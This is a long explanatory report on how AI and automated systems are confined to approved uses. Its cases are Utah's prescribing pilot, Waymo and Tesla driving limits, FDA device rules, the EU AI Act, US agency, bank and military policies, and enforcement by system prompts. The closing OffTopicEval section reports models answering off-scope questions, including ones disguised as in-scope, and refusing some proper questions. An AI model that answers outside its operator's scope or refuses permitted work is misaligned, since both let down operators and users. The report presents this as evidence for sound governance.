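Closing part of a domain is easier than closing all of it. When Utah removed flecainide and butalbital, patients on the other medicines could carry on as before. An organisation that can withdraw one task, one group of users or one permission is more likely to act on moderately bad news than one that can only switch the whole system off.

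People also need another way to get the work done. Patients in Utah can still ask a doctor to renew a prescription, so if the pilot ended, renewals might take them longer but they could still get their medicine. That would be less certain if clinics came to rely on the system and cut the staff who handle renewals. An approval for a system that many people will depend on should therefore specify who will do the work if the system stops.

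Seven months into the pilot, Doctronic was still in phase one. Its original term ran until October 2026, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had to make a new decision to extend it. The office's published list of contract changes does not include an extension. Without an extension, the company's exemption lapses and the ordinary rules apply again, even if nobody revokes it.

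## What have vehicles and medical devices shown?

Utah's pilot has produced only a few months of evidence. Cars and medical devices have a much longer record of operating under stated conditions, including cases where those conditions failed to prevent problems.

### Two ways to limit a car

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Its cars drive only in places and conditions that the company has approved, and in California they also need a state permit. Waymo opens each new city in steps, first with closed-course trials and then with phased tests on public roads, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. It also opens different types of road separately. CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* dates its first public freeway rides to November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area,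 Phoenix and Los Angeles. A year later, Waymo allowed freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

Tesla's Autopilot system steers within a lane and keeps a set speed and distance from the car in front, while the driver has to supervise throughout. Tesla tells the private owners of its cars which roads and conditions the system is meant for, but for years the software let them switch it on elsewhere.

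In 2016 a driver in Florida died when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck. Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on roads like this one, which was divided but had occasional intersections. The software allowed it anyway, at up to 90 miles an hour, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017). Consumer Reports adds that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes before the crash and the driver's hands had been on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

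The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American crashes but cannot order anyone to act on its findings, responded with a recommendation close to opt-in access. The recommendation, listed in the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, was that manufacturers should build in a safeguard that prevents partial automation from working in conditions it was not designed for, and that the federal regulator should verify that they have. Four years later, the board's chair complained in a letter that Tesla had still not responded, according to the Associated Press' *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (2021).

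Tesla argued that such limits do not apply to a driver-assistance system, because the driver decides where it is suitable. This argument has some merit. The driver can see a wet road or a junction that a map might miss, and a strict block would stop attentive drivers from using the system on some roads where they could do so safely. But the argument depends on drivers staying attentive, and the NTSB concluded from its investigations that people are poor at monitoring automation for long periods.

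### What the regulator found about Autopilot

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, can require recalls. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports its review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. The agency set aside 489 of them, for instance because the data were insufficient or another driver was at fault. The other 467 fell into three groups:

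| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something an attentive driver had time to react to | 211 |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |
| The driver turned off the automatic steering by accident, and the car left the road | 111 |

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal and apparently involved misuse that Tesla could have foreseen.

Only the slippery-road crashes, about 31% of the 467, clearly concern a boundary, since NHTSA notes that those conditions were outside Tesla's recommendations. The largest group, the frontal crashes, mainly concerned attention. For 109 of these, investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 it was five seconds or more, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads would have prevented some of these crashes too, but NHTSA does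 not say how many. One of its examples is a fatal crash in Virginia in July 2023, in which a Tesla on a rural highway with cross traffic hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer. Nearly six years earlier, after a very similar crash, the NTSB had asked carmakers to block use on unsuitable roads.

NHTSA could not say how often Autopilot crashes. Tesla mostly learns of a crash when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. The agency relied instead on the circumstances of each crash and on a comparison with other makers' driver-assistance systems. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with few limits on the system's use.

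Tesla disagreed with this analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled about two million cars. In its filing, Tesla accepted that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", and the remedy was mainly stronger warnings. By April 2024 NHTSA had identified 20 more crashes in cars with the new software and opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and that drivers could easily reverse that part. When testers covered the driver-facing camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

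Driving conditions have remained a problem for the more capable system Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving, which also needs a supervising driver. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) describes a federal inquiry opened in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, and another opened a year later into 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights.

### Waymo's crash record

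Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. These figures imply about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury and 93% fewer crashes injuring pedestrians, by the same comparison.

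Waymo's researchers estimate the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where Waymo operates. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary widely within a city. For crashes causing any injury, they adjust for the roughly 32% that people never report to the police. They make no such adjustment for serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look safer. The method has passed peer review, and anyone can download the data.

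One objection to comparing Waymo with the average human driver is that the average includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. A study with the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this objection by comparing Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those for recent models. Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims. Analysts also object that the cars keep to urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), and the comparison does not adjust for the time of day.

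The evidence also can't yet show whether Waymo's cars prevent deaths. American drivers have a little over one death for every 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three over the distance Waymo's cars have covered, too few for a reliable comparison.

Even with these limits, the result is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on the streets where the service is open. It also helps estimate the harm from keeping other streets closed. If the same rates held in a new city, there would be about two more serious crashes for every ten million miles driven by people instead of Waymo's cars. Trials before opening are meant to test whether those rates would hold.

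### Failures inside the approved area

Some of Waymo's worst faults appeared on roads it had already approved. In August 2025 the company released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The change interacted with an older feature that made the cars move out of the way of buses. As a result, some cars stopped for a school bus, then drove past it to get out of its way while its red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 police citations for this and no collisions.

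Waymo finished installing a software fix in November 2025 and recalled 3,067 vehicles the next month. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo could also have closed a smaller part of the domain. A letter citing 19 incidents in Austin had asked Waymo to stop operating at certain times, and NHTSA asked whether it would, but the recall report lists only the software update.

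The company acted faster over floods. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a 40-mile-an-hour road, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how Waymo changed its maps and weather rules the same day to keep every car away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Waymo could make this change before it had finished a software remedy.

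Waymo's cars have had more trouble with freeway construction. They drove into closed zones in the Phoenix area six times in April, and seven drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco area on one day in May, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving and, in June, recalled 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that every driverless car had new software by 29 June. Freeway service returned, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, but no collisions or injuries.

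California's motor vehicle department then added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on 11 November. The order covered only California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The taxis kept running on ordinary streets.

Road construction is a hard case for any list of approved conditions. The freeway was on Waymo's map and inside the approved area, but a row of cones had changed the conditions on part of it overnight. A map boundary cannot exclude such a place unless the car recognises it or somebody updates the map in time. The 95% reduction does not cover these incidents, because the comparison leaves out freeways.

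Both attempted repairs also suggest that a software update alone isn't enough evidence to reopen a domain. Waymo could have resumed freeway rides in one city, or only on routes without planned roadworks, and counted the incidents there before reopening the rest.

### What the two companies cannot prove

It is hard to tell how much boundaries contribute to the difference between Waymo's crash record and Tesla's, because the two systems differ in almost everything else. Waymo uses lidar, which measures distance with lasers, as well as radar and cameras, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. Waymo's cars do all the driving and can request advice from remote staff, whereas with Autopilot a driver shares the work and may have stopped paying attention. The data also differ, since Waymo's record is a crash rate on city streets and Tesla's is a set of crashes without reliable mileage.

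Ownership could also explain the difference in how quickly the two companies correct problems. Waymo owns all its cars and can restrict the whole fleet in a day without asking anyone. Tesla can also restrict its cars through a software update, but that would take a feature away from customers who paid for it.

NHTSA's comparison of Tesla with other makers is fairer, because the other makers' systems also have a human driver, but it did not isolate the effect of restricting where a system can be used. A better test would block one system on unsuitable roads in half the cars that have it, then compare crashes over all the miles both groups drove. Counting only the miles on Autopilot would miss crashes that happened after the system switched itself off.

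Tesla has chosen a policy much closer to Waymo's for its driverless cars, which is some evidence that boundaries matter more when no driver is there to take over. On 3 September 2026, it put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into service in Austin. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the company plans to add vehicles and locations gradually.

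### How a medical device gets its limits

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device for specific uses rather than in general. The manufacturer states what the device is for and which patients and conditions it covers, known as its indications for use, and the FDA reviews the evidence for those. A typical AI product might be cleared to flag possible bleeding on brain scans of adults so that a radiologist reads those scans first. This indication specifies the task, the patients and the software's authority, which extends to moving a scan up the queue but not to making the diagnosis.

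Most AI medical devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, with the same intended use and no technical differences that raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. This often requires performance tests but not a new clinical trial. A new type of device with low or moderate risk goes through a separate review, and the riskiest devices need full approval with stronger evidence. A hospital can learn from clearance that a tool was about as safe and effective as an earlier product for a stated use, but not how the tool will perform on the hospital's own scanners.

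### Updates within agreed limits

Until recently, a manufacturer that wanted to make a significant change to a cleared model had to go back to the FDA each time. In 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits with the device. The first of its three parts describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, such as retraining the model on scans from a new type of scanner. The second explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change, including the data it will use and the results the new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and how the changes could affect one another.

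Suppose the plan for the brain-scan tool requires any new version to find at least 90% of bleeds in a fixed set of test scans, with no more false alarms than before. A retrained version that finds 93% and meets the false-alarm limit can be released without a new submission. A version that also looks for tumours would need one however well it performed, because the plan has to keep the device within its intended use.

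This arrangement is much tighter than the "continuous system optimization" in Utah's agreement with Doctronic, but it still catches only the faults that someone thought to test for. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a change in one part of the software that affected an older feature. A similar plan would have caught it only if the tests had included a situation where the software could treat the car as blocking a stopped school bus.

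### Use beyond the label

The FDA's limits restrict the manufacturer far more than the doctor. Federal law bars the agency from interfering with a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device on a patient for any condition. A radiologist may therefore run the brain-scan tool on a 12-year-old, although the manufacturer generally may not promote it for children.

This resembles Tesla's argument that the driver decides, but doctors are in a better position than drivers. They have professional training, usually have more than a few seconds to decide, and may have to answer to a court or a licensing board for a bad decision. However, the judgement is harder with AI than with many drugs. A doctor prescribing a drug for an unlisted condition can often draw on published trials and knowledge of how the drug works. A radiologist could not tell from the brain-scan tool's output that it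 had been trained without scans of children. A hospital can be stricter than the law, and an age limit would be easy to apply here because the patient's age is already in the record.

### When a tool moves to another hospital

A diagnostic tool's alerts can become less reliable in a new hospital even if the software and its error rates stay the same. Suppose a tool correctly flags 90% of patients who have a disease and correctly clears 90% of those who don't. In the hospital that tested it, 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. The tool flags 90 of them, along with 90 healthy patients, so half its alerts are right. In a second hospital, only 10 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. The tool flags 9 of them and 99 healthy patients, so only about one alert in 12 is right, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

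Accuracy can change too, as it did between the four health systems in the sepsis study described earlier. Differences in how common sepsis was could not alone explain the gap, because the study measured accuracy by comparing pairs of patients, one with sepsis and one without. The patients, the records or the way staff recorded the diagnosis must have differed in some other way.

The sepsis study did not compare a device's performance at the hospitals whose data supported its clearance with its performance at new ones, so it cannot show how much performance a typical cleared tool loses when it is used somewhere new. But hospitals have the same reason as Waymo to test the technology in each new place.

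### Chatbots and decision support

General-purpose chatbots fit poorly into this system because the FDA's authority depends largely on what a supplier says its product is for. If the supplier does not promote a chatbot for diagnosis or treatment, the agency will usually not treat it as a medical device, even though the chatbot will answer medical questions. A doctor who asks such a chatbot for a diagnosis is practising medicine with a product that is not regulated as a medical device.

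Software with a medical purpose can also escape review. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software for health professionals from the device rules, provided that it does not analyse medical images or signals and that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA's earlier guidance treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device. Under guidance issued in January 2026, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules on such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The exclusion does not cover software that advises patients directly.

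The condition about independent review is hard to apply to a language model because, as Relins and Birks pointed out about policing, the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer. The nurse in the invented hospital would have to read all eleven sets of notes to check the ranking properly.

The FDA has begun to consider products that make an explicit medical claim. In November 2025 its digital health advisers met to discuss generative AI for mental health. The agency had not yet authorised any generative AI device for that use.

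This gives companies an odd incentive to sell general-purpose products and avoid medical claims. A company that builds a tool specifically for ranking emergency patients, and describes it that way, may need FDA review, while one that sells a general-purpose assistant and makes no medical claims may not, even though a nurse could use either for the same task. With the general-purpose assistant, the hospital may be the only organisation that ever decides whether that task is allowed.

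### Which lessons carry over

Experience in both sectors supports building limits into the machine where possible. Tesla's warning to owners did not stop them from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, whereas Waymo's change to its maps applied to every car on the day of the flood. A hospital could similarly give an agent no permission to change prescriptions, instead of telling staff not to ask it to.

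Waymo's record also supports closing part of a domain, as Utah did when it removed two medicines, and requiring a new trial before reopening it.

Vehicle safety measurement carries over less well to AI systems. Waymo can divide crashes by miles because miles on different city streets are reasonably comparable once researchers adjust for location. A million requests to a general-purpose assistant might include letters, recipes and questions about chest pain, so a hospital could learn very little about any one of these uses from a single error rate. Crashes are also easier to notice and count than plausible wrong answers.

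A car can check its position against a map, but an AI system has no equivalent map of tasks, since the same request for a summary can be for a letter or a triage decision. The change control plan has a similar problem. Its tests suit a tool that detects bleeding on brain scans, but a supplier's update to a general-purpose model can change its behaviour on thousands of tasks that no customer's test covers.

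A hospital can itself regain some of this by narrowing the task. It could put the assistant behind a form that accepts one patient's discharge record and returns one draft letter. The hospital could then test a fixed task, calculate the error rate per letter, and rerun a set of old records whenever the supplier changed the model. The model could still rank patients, but a nurse could not ask it to do so through that form.

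## How do governments, banks and armed forces sort uses of AI?

Building and testing a form for each task takes work, so an organisation with thousands of uses of AI has to decide which ones warrant that work. The European Union, the US civilian government, US bank supervisors and the US military have each written rules for deciding this. The rules differ in what triggers a review, who approves a use, and what happens when the use changes.

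### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI law starts with a denylist of nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. They include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The newest ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI that generates sexual images of children or of people who have not consented.

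High-risk uses, the next category, are legal but carry duties. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that already needs an independent safety assessment, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because its use appears on a list that covers recruitment, exam scoring, credit and several other fields. The list includes the triage of emergency patients, so it covers the nurse's question in the invented hospital. Suppliers of high-risk systems must test and document them, manage their risks and design them so that people can oversee them. Most other uses carry few duties or none.

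For most listed uses, the supplier certifies that its own system meets these requirements and needs no outside approval. It also decides whether the system is high-risk, under the supervision of national authorities. The Act combines default access with exclusions and a risk threshold.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The law firm Garrigues says this regulation entered into force on 27 July. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the duties will apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay is that the bodies writing the technical standards missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard.

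### When the supplier neither invites nor excludes a use

The duties depend on a system's intended purpose, which is hard to determine for a general-purpose product. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) propose that a system counts as high-risk if its supplier presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising or examples promote it.

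If a chatbot's supplier says nothing about triage, the chatbot would therefore count as a high-risk system in Europe but would usually fall outside the FDA's rules for medical devices in the United States.

Suppliers will probably respond by excluding every listed use in all their materials, which would move the burden to their customers. Under the Act, a deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's duties. If the hospital used its letter-writing assistant for triage, it would have to document and assess a model it did not build and cannot inspect. The original supplier would not have to hand over its documentation if it had clearly ruled out such a change. Few hospitals could manage that work, so in practice the rule would keep the assistant out of triage unless a supplier offered a version for that purpose.

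It is less clear what happens when a nurse pastes in the notes without permission, because the hospital has not decided to change anything. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility passes between suppliers and deployers. Its guidelines on classification are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

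### American civilian agencies

The Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for US federal agencies, issued its current rules on AI in April 2025. These rules, titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* and usually called M-25-21, encourage agencies to adopt AI quickly and require special safeguards only for "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must presume that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and hiring staff.

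M-25-21 requires an agency to test a high-impact system and write an impact assessment before deploying it. Someone who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency has to monitor the system, train its operators, make sure people can intervene, and collect feedback. Where appropriate, people affected by a decision must be able to get a human review and appeal. An agency that cannot meet these requirements has to stop using the system. This is a clear case of approval above a risk threshold, with the agency approving its own uses.

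An agency can avoid some or all of these requirements in several ways. A small, short pilot is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The same officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical work, but must recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB. An official can also document that a use on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact is not high-impact, usually because people rather than the AI provide the main basis for the decision. That finding does not expire, but the chief AI officer may revisit it.

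### What the federal inventory shows

US federal agencies have to publish an annual list of their AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the latest total as 3,611. Agencies labelled 445 of these (about 12%) high-impact, according to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a website that analyses the data. The total includes planned and retired uses but leaves out those of the military and the intelligence agencies.

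Agencies listed another 110 uses separately because M-25-21 presumes they are high-impact but officials decided they were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. That is roughly one for every four uses they labeled high-impact. Many agencies justified this by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to judge, and that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all.

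Waivers are rare. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes responses from agencies in April 2026, when they had to apply the safeguards or stop using the AI. Most did not mention waivers, and the Energy Department was one of the few with a waiver in use. It waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though the tool did not need one because the department had classified it as not high-impact.

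The deadline made some agencies act. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, and the Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. Other agencies reclassified their uses. The Environmental Protection Agency decided that a records management system was not high-impact, and the Energy Department did the same for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot. These changes may well be correct, since an AI office assistant seldom decides anyone's rights. But an agency facing a deadline has an obvious reason to prefer reclassifying a use to testing it for months, and the inventory does not give outsiders enough detail to tell whether that was the motive.

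It is also hard to tell how well agencies apply the safeguards. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* finds only 16 systems with a reported appeal process, but agencies left many of these fields blank, and a system with a blank field may still have a way to appeal.

Agencies' AI inventories mostly don't list individual uses of general-purpose assistants. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) calls for consolidated information on certain widely used commercial products instead of an entry for every use. The US International Trade Commission, for example, reports in its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) that between 1 and 100 people have Copilot for drafting documents, and gives the same range for sorting email. OMB's deputy director for management told a conference that more than three-quarters of the major agencies had given a chatbot to at least 10,000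 employees. Such an inventory can show that an agency bought a chatbot, but not that an employee is using it to compare job applicants.

### Hiring on both sides of the Atlantic

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, concluded that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work, the official's own review justifies the decision.

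Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this part. An AI summary or recommendation can strongly influence who gets a job, yet under OPM's reading the agency doesn't have to test the tool first or monitor it for adverse effects. OPM's reading also depends on officials doing an independent review, and a hiring manager with 300 applications may be no more likely than a busy police officer to read everything behind an AI summary.

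Under the EU's draft guidelines, by contrast, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from the classification. The AI Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but not if they profile people, as software that scores applicants usually does. A tool that assesses applicants and recommends some of them to a manager would therefore normally be high-risk in the EU but not high-impact in a US agency.

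The American test spares trivial uses, such as software that checks whether an application form is complete. But it makes the label depend on how carefully each official reads, which nobody can know when choosing the label.

### Banks

American bank supervisors had rules for sorting models long before chatbots. Their main guidance from 2011 was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and two other supervisors replaced on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers statistical and similar models that produce estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. A bank validates a model by examining its design and data and by comparing its estimates with what later happened. Banks generally do this before first use, but if the need is urgent, they can start using a model earlier, with limits on use or closer monitoring.

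The amount of checking depends on a model's "materiality", which combines how much business depends on the model and what the bank uses it for. Validation is tied to that use. If a bank has validated a model for car loans and wants to apply it to small businesses, the guidance recommends analysing the new use further and reviewing the existing controls, because even a sound and accurate model can be risky when misapplied.

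The bank approves its own models, but the guidance calls for "effective challenge" from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. This is stronger than the review under M-25-21. There, the independent reviewer's comments go into the file and to the official who accepts the risk, but that official can sign off despite any objections.

For conventional models, the scheme is close to opt-in access, with lighter treatment for immaterial models. It is voluntary, so supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

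The guidance also leaves out generative AI and agents, which the supervisors call "novel and rapidly evolving". They say a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for these. An opinion article in American Banker criticizes this for leaving bankers to sort out the hardest questions themselves. A loan officer might therefore see two AI outputs about the same applicant, a default-risk score from a model that experts validated and a chatbot's summary of the file that nobody validated. The summary could easily have more influence because it is easier to read.

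The exclusion is defensible, because comparing estimates with outcomes works well for default rates but not for free text, and rules written for one would fit the other badly. But the supervisors could have kept the principle that someone independent should examine a new use before it begins, since that doesn't depend on numbers.

### Autonomous weapons

M-25-21 does not cover national security systems. For these, OMB points to other policies, including the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It is departmental policy rather than law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it, but must notify Congress of any change within 30 days.

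The directive applies most strictly to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. They consider, among other things, whether commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase does not require a person to approve every shot. A commander might exercise judgement by choosing when and where to activate the weapon and what it may attack.

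Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including those that attack only targets an operator has selected and supervised systems that defend ships or bases against attacks too fast for people to handle one by one. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need. A weapon that has passed needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, targets or operating environment change substantially.

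This is opt-in access, and by far the strictest version among the four schemes. Any change of task or setting requires a new decision, and the people who approve a weapon are senior to those running the programme. But both groups belong to the same department, and the public cannot see how often approval is refused. Congress has required annual reports on approvals and deployments through 2029. The directive also restricts the military rather than its suppliers. One supplier, Anthropic, has fought the Pentagon over adding its own limits.

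A bigger gap is that the review applies only to weapons. Software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets to an officer is not an autonomous weapon, even if the officer has only seconds to consider each recommendation. As with the "principal basis" test, an AI system can fall below the directive's threshold because a person formally makes the decision.

### Nuclear weapons

Several governments have gone further for nuclear weapons and ruled out leaving decisions on their use to AI. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping people involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out those decisions. Congress later put a similar policy into the defence act for 2025. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a narrower promise because it does not mention the information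 behind the decision.

These commitments work as a denylist with a single entry. They still allow AI in early warning and intelligence analysis, where it might detect a false alarm or create one. An AI system could misread sensor data as a missile launch, and its warning could pass through several officers before it reached a president. This would meet the commitment because a person was involved at every step, but each officer might assume that an earlier one had checked the data. The commitments also lack inspections, so each country has to trust the others to comply.

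### The four schemes compared

| Scheme | What triggers review | Who approves | When a use changes | Type of policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A listed use or a regulated product | Usually the supplier, but an outside body for regulated products | A deployer who makes the use high-risk takes on the supplier's duties | Default access with exclusions, plus a risk threshold |
| M-25-21 | AI as a principal basis for an important decision | The agency | New assessment, if the use was already high-impact | Approval above a risk threshold |
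| US bank guidance | A material statistical model | The bank | Further analysis of the new use | Close to opt-in, but voluntary and without generative AI |
| Directive 3000.09 | A weapon that can select and attack targets by itself | Senior Pentagon officials | New review after a substantial change | Opt-in, with exemptions |

### Sorting by the people who want the use

In three of the four schemes, the organisation that wants to sell or use a system also decides how risky it is. A dispute at the Small Business Administration, a US agency that supports small firms, shows how this can go wrong. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency was piloting a model to detect fraud in pandemic loans but had not listed the pilot in its inventory. Managers told the agency's inspector general that the use was not high-impact, even though the model could flag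 a borrower's loan as fraudulent. The inspector general rightly disagreed, because M-25-21 lists detecting fraud against government services among the uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact.

The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a better process for identifying high-impact uses. So the mistake could be corrected, but it took an outside auditor to find it, and an auditor who checked only the inventory would have missed it.

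People who want a use sometimes rate its risk too high. OPM wrote its hiring memo because it thought agencies were being too cautious by treating any AI in hiring as high-impact. A rating partly reflects the incentives of the person who makes it, since fear of blame can raise it and a savings target can lower it. An organisation could reduce this problem by having someone outside the project rate the uses and by auditing a sample of those rated low-risk, where errors are least likely to be noticed.

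### Sorting before anyone knows where the output goes

All four schemes have rules for changes after a use is first sorted, but most of those rules depend on someone noticing the change and recognising that it matters. M-25-21 requires reassessment after a significant modification, but as part of the impact assessment, which an agency writes only for uses it has already called high-impact. The chief AI officer may reconsider the label of a use that started below that threshold, but has no fixed date for doing so. The bank guidance handles this better by suggesting that banks track models they consider immaterial and watch for conditions that would make them material.

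Suppose a federal agency lets its hiring staff use an assistant to summarise applications. The first official reads each application alongside its summary, so under OPM's reasoning the use is not high-impact. Six months later, a manager in another office uses the summaries, now in a shared folder, to choose whom to interview without opening the applications. The summaries are now the principal basis for the manager's decision, even though the software, its task and the first official's careful checking have not changed. Nobody made a choice that would obviously require a new review.

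The EU's rules would do better here, because recruitment is a listed use no matter who reads the summary. They would do no better if output from an unlisted use were later put to a listed one. For example, a company might use AI to summarise staff meetings, which the Act does not list, and a manager might later search the summaries for evidence about whom to promote, which the Act does list. The EU would count several linked AI systems as one if together they served a high-risk purpose, but here a person makes the link by searching the summaries.

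If an approval names the decisions that may rely on the output, the agency can check whether people keep to it. Suppose it traced 60 randomly chosen summaries and found none that had influenced a decision outside the approval. By the rule of three, it could be 95% confident that the true share of such summaries was below about 5%. Tracing would miss a summary that someone had copied into an email or repeated in a meeting, so the agency would also have to ask the managers making the decisions what they had read.

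## How is a boundary enforced?

After approving a domain, an organisation still has to keep people and software inside it. It can do this in four ways, from weakest to strongest: a written policy, instructions to the model, training or filters that make a model decline other tasks, and permissions held outside the model. A policy works only if people obey it. Instructions, training and filters rely on a model, which will sometimes misjudge a request. Permissions are strongest because they are enforced by ordinary software, which can block an action whatever the model produces.

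### Policies and instructions

A written policy sets out which uses the organisation allows and lets managers discipline staff who ignore it. But staff may not have read it, and a hurried nurse is unlikely to look it up before using the system. An organisation still needs a policy alongside stronger controls, because only a policy covers what people do with an answer after they copy it out of the system.

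Instructing the model takes almost as little effort. A developer writes a "system prompt", which the model receives before each conversation. It might tell the model to help with letters to patients and decline everything else. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by writing system prompts for 21 assistants with narrow jobs, such as helping bank customers or scheduling medical appointments. They asked each assistant questions that belonged to its job, exam questions on unrelated subjects, and the same exam questions reworded to look as if they belonged. The table shows the error rates in English for four of the models.

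| Model | Proper questions refused | Unrelated questions answered | Disguised questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.4% | 30.3% | 95.8% |

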